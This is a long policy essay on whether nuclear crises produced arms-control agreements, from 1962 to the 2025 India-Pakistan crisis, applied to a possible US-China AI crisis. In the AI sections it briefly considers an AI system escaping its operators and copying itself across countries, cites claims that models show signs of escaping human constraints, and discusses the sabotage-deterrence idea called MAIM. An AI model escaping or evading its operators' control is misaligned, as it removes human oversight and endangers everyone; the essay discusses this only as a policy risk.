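On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck targets inside Pakistan. The fighting spread to air bases before a ceasefire on 10 May. The two countries' directors of military operations arranged the ceasefire over their own hotline, which dates from 1971. CSIS's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in South Asia* describes that hotline as the most consistently used link between the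 two countries. Nineteen months after the ceasefire, India and Pakistan had still not reached a new nuclear agreement.

None of the four conditions was clearly missing. Each country could destroy the other's cities, only the governments had nuclear weapons, and both armies obeyed the ceasefire order after some early violations. Specialists had already proposed extending the 2005 agreement to cruise missiles, and India used cruise missiles in the fighting. Neither government could sign an agreement on behalf of the gunmen whose attack had started the crisis, but a rule on missile tests would not have required that.

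The leaders may not have been frightened enough to make concessions. Both governments claimed victory, and the Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* argues that in this crisis and the earlier ones, Indian and Pakistani leaders were more restrained about nuclear weapons than people commonly think and managed escalation rather well. Leaders who believe they kept control have less reason to make concessions afterwards.

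India and Pakistan may also expect outsiders to stop their next crisis. According to *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments*, a third party that wants to manage a South Asian crisis has to persuade both rivals to put its wishes ahead of their own plans. In 2025 the United States announced the ceasefire before either country did, although India denied any mediation. Kennedy and Khrushchev, by contrast, could not appeal to a more powerful country.

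Political conditions were also unfavorable. The last official talks on nuclear measures had been in December 2012, and India insisted that it would not negotiate with Pakistan until militant attacks stopped. Kingdon's account of policy windows fits this case better than the four conditions do, because a proposal was available but neither leader had much to gain at home from pursuing it.

### What the record does to the three explanations

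The evidence gives little support to the claim that nuclear crises generally produce agreements. It gives more support to the narrower claim that they do so when a leader fears imminent nuclear war. The cases in which Cohen finds such fear include Khrushchev in 1962, Mao in 1969 and Musharraf in 2002. Agreements followed two of these three crises within 24 months, and the exception was the one in which the rivals had no measure ready. Three cases can't establish a pattern, especially when Cohen chose them to study fear, but they suggest that fear is most likely to lead to an agreement when the rivals already have a measure ready to sign.

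Agreements reached in quiet periods best support the explanation based on shared interests. The superpowers could reach the Outer Space Treaty and SALT I without a crisis because each expected to benefit. But shared interests alone don't explain the timing. India and Pakistan had as much interest in notice of missile tests in 1999, when the drafters at Lahore included it in their text, as in 2005, when the two countries signed a formal agreement on it.

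The four conditions account for 1969 and Kargil, but less clearly for Berlin, and they do not explain May 2025. It is also easy to find a missing condition once the outcome is known. At most, the conditions make an agreement possible. Between late 1979 and late 1983, the United States and the Soviet Union met all four but reached no new nuclear agreement. Relations had collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Senate never approved SALT II.

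Bidgood's point about beliefs helps explain some of the remaining cases. *A New Nuclear Arms Race Is a Real Possibility* (Bidgood, 2022) describes how Ronald Reagan drew the opposite of the usual lesson from the Cuban missile crisis. He thought Khrushchev had backed down because the United States had far more nuclear weapons, and he used this to justify an arms build-up. A president who reads a crisis that way may want more weapons after the next one.

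Beliefs aren't enough either. Kennedy already wanted a test ban in 1961, when the Berlin crisis ended without one.

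## Whether the agreements born of crises slowed the arms race

A count of agreements gives a hotline upgrade the same weight as a treaty that eliminates missiles, and it includes agreements that changed nothing. An agreement between nuclear rivals can be useful by stopping the behaviour it bans, slowing the growth of arsenals, making war less likely, or making later agreements easier to reach. The 1963 test ban ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, but both countries kept building weapons. People still disagree about whether the 1963 agreements made war less likely or made stronger treaties easier to reach.

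### Testing moved underground

Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* lists each country's tests by year. These are the American and Soviet figures for the years around the treaty, with a few underwater tests counted as atmospheric.

| Year | US, atmosphere | US, underground | Soviet, atmosphere | Soviet, underground | Both countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 27 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 48 |
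| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 34 | 0 | 111 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 | 69 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 | 175 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 47 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 | 54 |
| 1965 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 14 | 52 |
| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 | 66 |
| 1967 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 17 | 59 |
| 1968 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 17 | 73 |

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere after signing the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. Their earlier testing moratorium lasted less than three years, but it was harder to keep because it also covered underground tests.

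France and China refused to sign, and their behaviour suggests that the treaty made a difference. By Fedchenko's figures, they carried out 69 atmospheric tests between them after 1963, the last in China in 1980. The comparison probably overstates the treaty's effect somewhat, since both countries had newer weapons programmes and more left to learn from testing.

Whether the superpowers tested less often after 1963 depends on whether the comparison includes the testing moratorium, which ran from November 1958 to September 1961, according to the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*. With the moratorium included, testing did not decline, as they carried out 454 tests in the eight years before 1963 and 471 in the eight years after it. Without those months, the rate fell from almost 90 tests a year to about 59. About two-thirds of all American and Soviet tests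 took place after 1963.

The treaty disrupted Soviet testing more than American testing. The United States was already testing mostly underground in 1962, and it continued underground testing at about the same rate after the treaty. The Soviet Union had tested underground only twice before the treaty. Its tests fell from 79 in 1962 to 9 in 1964, and it took years to build up to about 20 a year. This fits Robert McNamara's argument to the Senate that the treaty would prolong the American lead.

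### Fallout

Many people in 1963 wanted a test ban to stop fallout. Concern had grown after 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini exploded with twice the expected force and contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. According to Physics Today's *The first nuclear test ban treaty*, people saw the treaty as a way to protect the environment as much as a way to ease tension.

Fallout declined. Nuclear tests had nearly doubled the radioactive carbon-14 in the northern hemisphere's air by the mid-1960s, and more than half of the excess had gone by the mid-1970s, mostly into oceans and plants. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at a little over 0.1 millisieverts, about a twentieth of the natural background, and had fallen to about 0.005 by 2000. Old fallout would have decayed without a treaty, but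 the treaty kept the two biggest testers from adding more.

Underground tests could still release radioactive material into the air. In April 1966 an American test in Nevada called Pin Stripe released a radioactive cloud that drifted towards the Midwest. The National Security Archive reports that officials temporarily kept a herd of dairy cows off the grass. The Atomic Energy Commission later concluded that there had been no risk to health.

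Estimates of how many people fallout killed vary widely. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War estimated in 1991 that atmospheric tests would cause about 430,000 cancer deaths worldwide by 2000 and 2.4 million eventually. American government scientists later calculated the doses people had received and applied standard risk estimates, which gave about 11,000 extra cancer deaths in the United States. The economist Keith Meyers compared death rates in American counties with different amounts of fallout from the Nevada tests and estimated 340,000 to 460,000 deaths between 1951 and 1973. His method could detect harm that the standard risk estimates miss, but it could also attribute to fallout some deaths caused by other differences between the counties.

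None of these figures estimates how many lives the treaty saved, because that would require guessing how many more atmospheric tests there would have been. Even if the lowest estimates are right, continued testing at the 1962 pace would probably have killed thousands of people. Preventing such deaths is the best-supported benefit of the 1963 agreements, and it would have been worthwhile even if the treaty did nothing to slow the arms race.

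### The arsenals kept growing

The American government has published its yearly stockpile totals, most recently in the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). Soviet figures are outside estimates. *Cuban Missile Crisis*, an article by Kristensen and Norris for the Federation of American Scientists, puts the Soviet total for 1962 at about 3,350 weapons. Most of the other Soviet figures below come from the Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*.

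| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | about 3,350 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,144 |
| 1967 | 31,255 (peak) | fewer than 10,000 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,235 |
| 1985 | 23,368 | 38,582 |
| 1986 | 23,317 | about 40,000 (peak) |

Estimates of the peak Soviet warhead stockpile vary. TIME gives 40,159 and the Carnegie Endowment (2005) more than 40,700, while Russia's atomic energy minister said in 1993 that it had been 45,000. By any of these figures, the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than twice as many warheads in 1986 as during the Cuban missile crisis. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) puts the worldwide peak at more than 70,000.

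The arsenals might have grown even faster without the test ban. The American stockpile grew by about 3,300 warheads a year between 1955 and 1962, but by only about 1,100 a year from 1962 to 1967. If the earlier pace had continued, the United States would have had about 42,000 warheads in 1967, nearly 11,000 more than it did. A supporter of the treaty could credit it with that difference.

The Soviet figures undermine that claim. The Soviet arsenal grew by about 450 warheads a year before the missile crisis, 930 a year from 1962 to 1965, and more than 1,300 a year over the following decade. If the treaty had slowed the American build-up, it would probably have slowed the Soviet one too. More likely, the United States was finishing a build-up while the Soviet Union was trying to catch up.

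It is also hard to see how a ban on atmospheric tests could have limited the number of warheads. A country needs tests to develop a new design, but once the design works it can make thousands of copies. France and China kept testing in the atmosphere for years and still had fewer than 200 warheads each in 1975. The treaty did not address what *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) gives as the main causes of the American build-up: rivalry between the armed services, the belief that superiority would bring security, and an overactive idea of deterrence.

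The treaty may have had more effect on the kinds of weapons the two countries built. They could no longer test anything like the Soviet 50-megaton bomb of 1961, or explode weapons at high altitude to learn how well missile defences would work. The total explosive power of the American arsenal fell steadily from the mid-1960s, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997). But the United States also had military reasons to replace large bombs with smaller warheads on more accurate missiles, so the treaty may have contributed little to this decline.

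The missile crisis may have made the arms race worse. Kristensen and Norris write that it fuelled a build-up of weapons that either side could launch quickly against the other's nuclear forces. Shortly after the crisis, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told John McCloy that the Americans would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. The Soviet leadership had planned many of its new missiles before the crisis, so the crisis can't explain the whole build-up. But if it strengthened the case in Moscow for the test ban, it probably did the same for building more missiles.

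India and Pakistan also went on building weapons, despite their agreements of 2004–2007. According to the Atomic Archive, they had 38 and 44 warheads in 2005. By 2025 they had about 180 and 170, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries have nuclear weapons, and how many?*

Arsenals shrank most quickly when the Cold War ended. The American stockpile fell from 22,217 warheads in 1989 to 13,708 in 1992. Many of the weapons the United States retired were short-range ones that no treaty limited. Kristensen and Norris point out that arms control agreements have traditionally not required either superpower to destroy warheads, and have not covered weapons in storage.

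### What the hotline did

The hotline opened on 30 August 1963. Its first real use was an American message officially informing the Soviet government that Kennedy had been assassinated, according to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*. Leaders first used it in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, and the United States supported Israel.

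Simon and Simon (2017) give the most detailed account of those exchanges in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*. They find that nobody used the hotline during the three weeks of rising tension before the war, when it might have helped most. Premier Kosygin sent his first message to President Johnson on 5 June, about six hours after the fighting began. It called for an end to the fighting but proposed nothing specific, and Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet officials wrote it before the war started, perhaps to gain time. By 10 June the two leaders had exchanged 19 messages.

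The hotline worked best on 8 June. Israeli forces had attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and American aircraft were flying towards it. Soviet commanders could have mistaken them for the start of an American intervention. Johnson told Kosygin what had happened and why the aircraft were there, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, was with Johnson during the exchanges. He later called this a very successful use of the line, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

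Two days later, as Israeli troops advanced in Syria, Kosygin warned over the hotline that if they did not stop within hours, the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions, including military". Thompson checked the Russian text to make sure that it said "including military". Some of Johnson's advisers worried that a polite answer would look like backing down. Johnson sent a calm one anyway, and the two men exchanged six messages in little more than three hours. The tension eased when it became clear that Israel had accepted a ceasefire.

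It is hard to say whether the hotline made that morning safer. It let Johnson answer before Kosygin's deadline, which might have been impossible with the eleven-hour delays of 1962. But it also let Kosygin deliver an ultimatum with a deadline of a few hours. A Soviet intelligence officer had lunch with an American official that day to find out how Washington would respond to Soviet intervention, but by then the hotline exchange was over. Simon and Simon take this as a sign that leaders using a fast channel can miss useful information that arrives more slowly.

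By one count, one side or the other used the hotline in eleven known episodes during the Cold War. *Was There Really a Red Telephone Hotline During the Cold War* lists several, including the wars of 1971 and 1973 and Jimmy Carter's protest at the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. It also notes that there is no evidence the line ever averted a nuclear disaster. Such evidence might not exist even if the line had averted one, because nobody can show that a misunderstanding would have caused a war. The Liberty message is only modest evidence of the hotline's value, since American diplomats were telling the Soviet government the same thing through the embassies.

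### A step or a safety valve

Supporters of the test ban hoped that it would lead to more ambitious agreements. According to the Nuclear Museum, the US State Department concedes that the treaty had little practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons but considers it an important precedent. Kennedy and Macmillan had made much the same argument to Khrushchev before the treaty. The treaty did not lead to more ambitious agreements at first, since talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964.

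The link to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is more plausible. The treaty's preamble refers to the test ban's promise to seek an end to all nuclear tests. More than a hundred countries had signed the test ban, so many governments without nuclear weapons had already accepted a nuclear restriction. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, argues that the test ban also slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

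The UN General Assembly had called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, before the missile crisis. Negotiators could not finish the treaty until Washington and Moscow had reached an understanding about West Germany. A country could also comply with the test ban while developing a bomb. India signed the ban in 1963 and tested underground in 1974.

The case that the 1963 agreements led to SALT I is weaker. The 1972 limits on missiles depended on satellites that could count Soviet silos and, if Ferguson is right, on the Soviet Union having caught up in strategic forces. The build-up that the test ban failed to prevent may therefore have contributed more to SALT I than the ban did. The 1963 agreements did clearly lead to improvements in the hotline, which the two countries moved to satellites under a 1971 agreement and upgraded to send images under another in 1984.

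Critics argue that the test ban relieved public pressure that might otherwise have forced governments to do more. Fallout had made the arms race a danger to ordinary families, and the treaty mostly removed that danger without stopping the race. The historian Paul Boyer described how American activism against nuclear weapons gave way to apathy after 1963. The three governments did not resume joint talks on a comprehensive test ban until 1977, and the United States declined to continue them in 1982, according to NTI's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Test Atmosphere, Outer Space and Under Water*. Countries signed a comprehensive treaty in 1996. It is still not in force because nine of the countries that must ratify it have not done so, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

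This argument is right about what happened to public pressure, but it works only if a comprehensive ban was achievable. In the spring of 1963 it wasn't, because talks over inspections were deadlocked and the American military was opposed. The realistic alternative that summer was no treaty. The critics have a stronger case about the later 1960s, when continued fallout might have kept enough people angry to force another attempt. Nobody can know whether that attempt would have succeeded, and people would have kept breathing and eating the fallout in the meantime.

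### What rivals gave up after a crisis

Most agreements that closely followed nuclear crises either stopped or limited a practice that governments lost little by giving up, or gave governments a way to warn and reassure each other. Both sides remained free to build more weapons. The 1974 limit on underground tests went a little further by capping explosions at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. But a country could still develop very destructive warheads below that limit.

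Treaties limiting the number of long-range weapons came from long negotiations, usually well away from a crisis. The closest thing to an exception is the outline agreement that Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev reached at Vladivostok in November 1974, thirteen months after the American nuclear alert. It limited each side to 2,400 missiles and bombers. By then the SALT talks had lasted five years, and the treaty that followed, SALT II, never came into force.

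The new US–China channel for AI incidents resembles the 1963 hotline. An AI version of the test ban might forbid a visible and harmful practice, such as using AI to attack hospitals, while letting developers keep training more capable models. Such a ban could save many lives, as the test ban probably did. But the agreements of 1963 did not slow the development of nuclear weapons, so they offer no precedent for an AI crisis slowing the development of AI itself.

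## Whether both sides would feel vulnerable

The Soviet Union was much weaker than the United States in October 1962, but it could still have killed millions of Americans, and Kennedy knew it. Both countries were therefore vulnerable, which was one of the four conditions behind the agreements of 1963. An AI shock might not make both the American and Chinese governments feel vulnerable. One country might suffer far more than the other, or each might hope to escape the danger by getting further ahead in AI.

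### The unequal balance of 1962

Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, worked out which weapons each side had available during the crisis.

| October–November 1962 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear warheads | about 26,400 | about 3,300 |
| Strategic warheads ready for use | about 3,500 | about 300 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 182 | 42 |
| Submarine missiles within range | 112 | none |
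| Strategic bombers | 1,479 | about 160 |

The American total is slightly higher than the official figure for 1962. The United States was adding about 200 warheads a month at the time.

The United States had about twelve times as many usable strategic warheads as the Soviet Union, and a Soviet general later recalled that Khrushchev's advisers put the ratio at 17 to 1. Air defences also reduced the threat from the 300 Soviet warheads, since most would have travelled on bombers that first had to get past American and Canadian fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.

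But if only one in twenty of the 300 had got through, and each had killed 300,000 people, 4.5 million Americans would have died. The Soviet Union also had weapons much closer to their targets. Six to eight of the missiles in Cuba were operational by 28 October, according to Norris, and more than 550 others in the Soviet Union could hit Europe or American bases and allies in Asia.

Kennedy seems to have thought about the balance this way from the start. On the first day of the crisis, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, asked how much the missiles in Cuba changed the balance. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, answered that the Joint Chiefs said "substantially" but he thought "not at all". "They've got enough to blow us up now anyway," Kennedy said a little later, according to the transcript in University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October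 1962*. Many American intelligence experts disagreed with McNamara, but they were arguing about how much worse the danger had become, and nobody at the meeting suggested that the United States was safe.

*The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an essay by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter from a few years before the crisis, makes the standard objection to this reasoning. It argues that ten hydrogen bombs, commonly thought enough to deter an attacker, deter nobody unless they can survive the first attack and then reach their targets. Soviet forces in 1962 were open to this objection, since an American first strike might have destroyed most of them. But Kennedy would have had to risk losing several cities if the strike didn't destroy nearly all of them.

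### Whether American superiority decided the crisis

Some scholars think the size of the American arsenal did matter, because Khrushchev was the one who backed down. Kroenig (2013) argues that a country with more nuclear weapons expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of one. Suppose that winning a crisis is worth 20 units to each side, and that a war would do 50 units of harm to the stronger side and 100 to the weaker side. The stronger side can then accept up to a 40 percent chance of war, and the weaker side only 20 percent. If the risk rises above 20 percent, the weaker side should give way first. Kroenig also finds that the side with more nuclear weapons has won more often in crises since 1945.

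Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, using different data, find that countries with nuclear weapons are no more likely than others to succeed when they make threats. Kroenig objects that almost nothing predicts success in their data, not even conventional military strength, so the data may be faulty. The two studies also cover different questions. Simply having nuclear weapons could be of little use for coercion, even if having more of them than a nuclear rival helps.

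In *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a 1982 essay in Time, Rusk, McNamara and four other senior Kennedy officials rejected the superiority view. They argued that American ships, troops and aircraft near Cuba had decided the outcome, and added that "no one of us ever reviewed the nuclear balance for comfort". That is hard to test, but they did have the figures. Kennedy heard that the United States had at least four times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, and on 27 October an official prepared a memorandum comparing the two sides' forces for his advisers. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021), a study based on Kennedy's tapes, gives the officials better support, finding that his advisers' choices depended heavily on whether they thought the Soviet Union could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

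Ruiz and Preble (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, using declassified records of the Cuban missile crisis and three later crises. They argue that leaders facing nuclear war found superiority irrelevant at best, and that a country needs only enough weapons to retaliate after any attack.

This dispute is mostly about who won the crisis. American nuclear superiority may help explain why Khrushchev took his missiles out of Cuba, although Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey in return. But superiority doesn't explain why the stronger side also wanted an agreement afterwards. Even in Kroenig's theory, the stronger country would suffer terribly in a war, which is enough to meet the vulnerability condition.

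### When a shock makes restraint worthwhile

A government deciding whether to keep racing can weigh its expected gain from leading against its expected share of the harm from a common disaster. It has a reason to race as long as the gain is larger.

Suppose two countries are racing to build an advanced AI system. Winning is worth 100, each country would lose 300 in a disaster, and a pause that both keep is worth zero. Each has an even chance of winning and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of disaster. The expected gain is 50 and the expected loss is 30, so both keep racing.

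Then a shock convinces both governments that the chance of disaster is 40 percent. The expected loss rises to 120, and both would now prefer a pause to the race as it stands. But each could also race harder. Suppose a government believes that a crash programme would raise its chance of winning to 90 percent.

If the government blames the technology, it expects a 40 percent chance of disaster whoever wins. The crash programme raises its expected gain to 90, which is still less than 120, so the government prefers the pause.

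If a government blames its rival for an AI crisis, it may think that its own system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and the rival's has a 70 percent chance. If it also thinks each side is equally likely to win the AI race, it would still put the overall risk of disaster at 40 percent. But if it thinks it has a 90 percent chance of winning, that estimate falls to 16 percent (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 70).

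| After the shock | Expected gain | Chance of disaster | Expected loss | Gain minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race as before | 50 | 40% | 120 | −70 |
| Race harder, blaming the technology | 90 | 40% | 120 | −30 |
| Race harder, blaming the rival | 90 | 16% | 48 | +42 |

A country that blames its rival therefore has reason to race harder, as in the earlier example, where each country thought it was the more careful one. Both countries can believe they will get a 90 percent chance of winning, even though at most one of them can be right. Both would need to blame the technology to agree on a pause, because if only one did, the other would refuse.

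Blame matters less if neither side thinks it can make itself safe on its own. On 16 October 1962 Kennedy blamed Khrushchev, saying, "He's the one that's playing God, not us." But no crash programme would have made American cities safe within the next few years. The Soviet leaders could build more missiles but had no way to stop the American ones. Both sides could therefore want an agreement without deciding whose fault the crisis was.

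### Which AI dangers the two countries share

A government might also refuse a pause if it expected winning to bring a lasting advantage. If leading were worth 400 in the example instead of 100, a 50% chance of winning would be worth 200. Both countries would then keep racing after the shock, even if both blamed the technology for it.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and thinks countries' incentives may be sensitive to the size of this gap. Seven months is short compared with the four years in which only the United States had atomic bombs. The lead would matter more if the leading country expected its AI systems to speed up their own development, because the gap might then widen before the other country could respond.

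Finke also assumes that governments willing to negotiate limits on AI would fear it about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He thinks fear on that scale helps explain why countries accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the treaty required inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, so it doesn't show that the two leading powers would accept them.

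Many of the harms people expect from AI would not produce this kind of fear. Some would be gradual. If AI slowly put people out of work or made public information less reliable, the two governments might never face a week like the one in October 1962. Other harms might fall mainly on one country. In the example, if one country stood to lose 300 in a disaster and the other only 60, the second country's expected loss after the shock would be 24. It would keep racing and might even welcome the harm to its rival.

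Loss of control is the clearest candidate for a danger that the United States and China share. An AI system that had escaped its operators could copy itself to computers in either country, and having built the system would not protect either one. Goldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, argues that the two countries have an "obvious shared interest" in preventing this and in keeping dangerous AI from criminals and terrorists. He compares this to how the superpowers limited the spread of nuclear weapons while competing in almost everything else. But he calls the shared interest only a "theoretical" reason to cooperate, and looks first to AI companies to act.

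Even loss of control might not look like a shared danger at the time. If a Chinese model escaped, American officials could blame careless Chinese developers, as in the last row of the table, and conclude that the world needed American AI to stay ahead. A similar escape from an American company soon afterwards would make that position much harder to defend.

An attack on the financial system is the other likely candidate. The American and Chinese economies are linked through trade, dollar payments and China's holdings of American government debt, so a criminal group that used AI to corrupt bank records or stop payments could hurt both. The losses would be immediate and easy to count. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), analysts discussed this kind of attack around the presidents' meeting in May 2026. But the two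 governments would see it as a common danger only if neither suspected the other of being behind it.

This danger could lead to an agreement even if neither country gave up the race. The superpowers cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty while building thousands more weapons, and the United States and China could likewise try to keep advanced models away from criminals. Even that would require a sacrifice from China, because its developers publish many of the most widely used open-weight models.

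### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If AI itself doesn't make the two countries feel equally vulnerable, they might still be able to make each other vulnerable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that if one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, for example with cyberattacks on its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

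The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains why rivals would want to stop a state from building superintelligence. The state could undermine their security if it kept control of the superintelligence, and every country would be in danger if it lost control. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project even if they don't know which would happen.

In the earlier example, racing was worth 50 − 30, or 20, to each country before the shock. Suppose sabotage would stop four out of five projects, whichever country ran them. The expected gain would fall to 10 and the expected loss to 6, so racing would be worth only 4. A project that costs 10 to run would no longer be worth starting. The leader would also have a new reason to negotiate, because its rivals could take away its lead.

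Mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of retaliation after a nuclear attack, which would be hard to miss. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a government has to strike first, against a rival's project whose purpose and progress it may misjudge. It might attack a harmless training run or discover a dangerous one too late. The sabotage might also fail if the rival has spread its work over many sites or kept copies of the model elsewhere, and the rival might treat the attempt as an act of war.

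*The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that MAIM has no stable equilibrium. In a stable equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. The essay also argues that uncertainty about when a rival would strike makes miscalculation more likely.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an advantage that nobody could overcome. They argue that states would threaten sabotage anyway, so the useful question is how to make those threats more stable. For example, governments could warn each other which projects would provoke an attack, and put large data centres far from cities.

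This is a good answer to people who dislike the idea of sabotage, but a weaker one to people who think it would go wrong. States might be tempted to sabotage each other's projects and still be bad at judging when to do it. The strategy also depends on each side knowing roughly what the other is building, so it would work better alongside an agreement to share that information. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty supported nuclear deterrence in a similar way, by keeping both superpowers open to retaliation.

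### What the two governments say they fear

President Trump's public statements about AI changed during the autumn of 2026. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early October he announced a task force on superintelligence led by the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. A month later he said he didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported.

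Trump and Xi both spoke about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said that superintelligence had harmful elements that needed careful management, but opposed global rules that might control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi called on the two countries to coordinate to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation on superintelligence, but EconoTimes notes that the ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

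Xi has been more consistent. In July he called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that a runaway increase in AI capabilities could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on this danger to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

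The Chinese statements come closer to blaming the technology, whoever builds it, while Trump, in his comment about guardrails, treated falling behind China as a danger to weigh against the others. But China also has a competitive reason to favour shared rules, because limits on AI tend to help whoever is behind. According to Fudan University, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that China was interested in guardrails because of that lead.

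If the American or Chinese government feared AI as Kennedy and Khrushchev came to fear nuclear war, it should be willing to make sacrifices to reduce the danger, such as slowing development or accepting outside inspection of its data centres. Neither has announced a limit on how capable a model its developers may train. The clearest American restrictions aimed at China, the controls on advanced chips, are meant to keep the United States ahead, and China is building up its chip industry so that it can do without American chips. Both governments now say publicly that AI could be dangerous, but they still act as though falling behind would be worse.

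## Whether anyone could establish what happened and who was to blame

After an AI shock, a government has reason to want a pause if it blames the technology, and to race harder if it blames its rival. Where it places the blame depends partly on what it can find out. In October 1962 the United States had photographs of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but after an AI disaster, investigators might not know for weeks whether AI was involved.

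### How governments traced nuclear events

An American U-2 photographed the missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962. Analysts recognised them partly from Soviet missile manuals that a spy, Oleg Penkovsky, had passed to the West. On 25 October Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, asked Valerian Zorin in the Security Council whether the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba. Zorin replied that he was not in an American courtroom, and Stevenson showed the council the photographs.

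People still had to trust the country that had taken the pictures. Eighteen months earlier, Stevenson had shown the UN a photograph of a bomber supposedly flown by Cuban defectors, not knowing that the CIA had painted the Cuban markings on it. In 1962 Khrushchev ended the argument within days by agreeing to remove the missiles.

Nuclear tests leave physical evidence. On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet test, held on 29 August. Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. The Soviet news agency responded with a vague statement about large blasting works, but few people doubted that the bomb was Soviet.

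To identify a nuclear explosion from its debris, investigators draw air through a filter on an aircraft or at a ground station. Chemists then separate the radioactive elements in the trapped particles and measure how much of each is present. A reactor runs for months, so long-lived fission products build up in it while short-lived ones decay. A bomb makes them all almost instantly, so a sample rich in short-lived products suggests a recent explosion.

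The proportions also show when the explosion happened. Barium-140 has a half-life of about 12.8 days and zirconium-95 about 64 days, and a nuclear explosion makes roughly equal numbers of both atoms. The ratio of barium to zirconium atoms therefore halves about every 16 days (1/12.8 − 1/64 = 1/16). If chemists find one barium atom for every four zirconium atoms, the explosion happened about 32 days earlier. Other elements in the sample show whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium, and weather records show where the air came from.

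Underground nuclear tests send out seismic waves, and seismologists locate the tests by comparing when the waves reach different stations. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while most earthquakes come from blocks of rock slipping past each other, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. After North Korea's first test, in October 2006, seismic stations detected the explosion immediately, and a week later the United States announced that air samples had confirmed the test.

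These methods work less well without debris. In the Vela incident, on 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite designed to detect nuclear tests recorded a double flash over the sea south of Africa. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere produce a double flash because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball. But American aircraft searched for debris and found none. A White House panel of scientists concluded that the signal was probably not a nuclear explosion and might have come from a tiny meteoroid hitting the satellite. Other government scientists thought it was a test, and President Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried it out. Israel has never admitted to a test, and the dispute continues.

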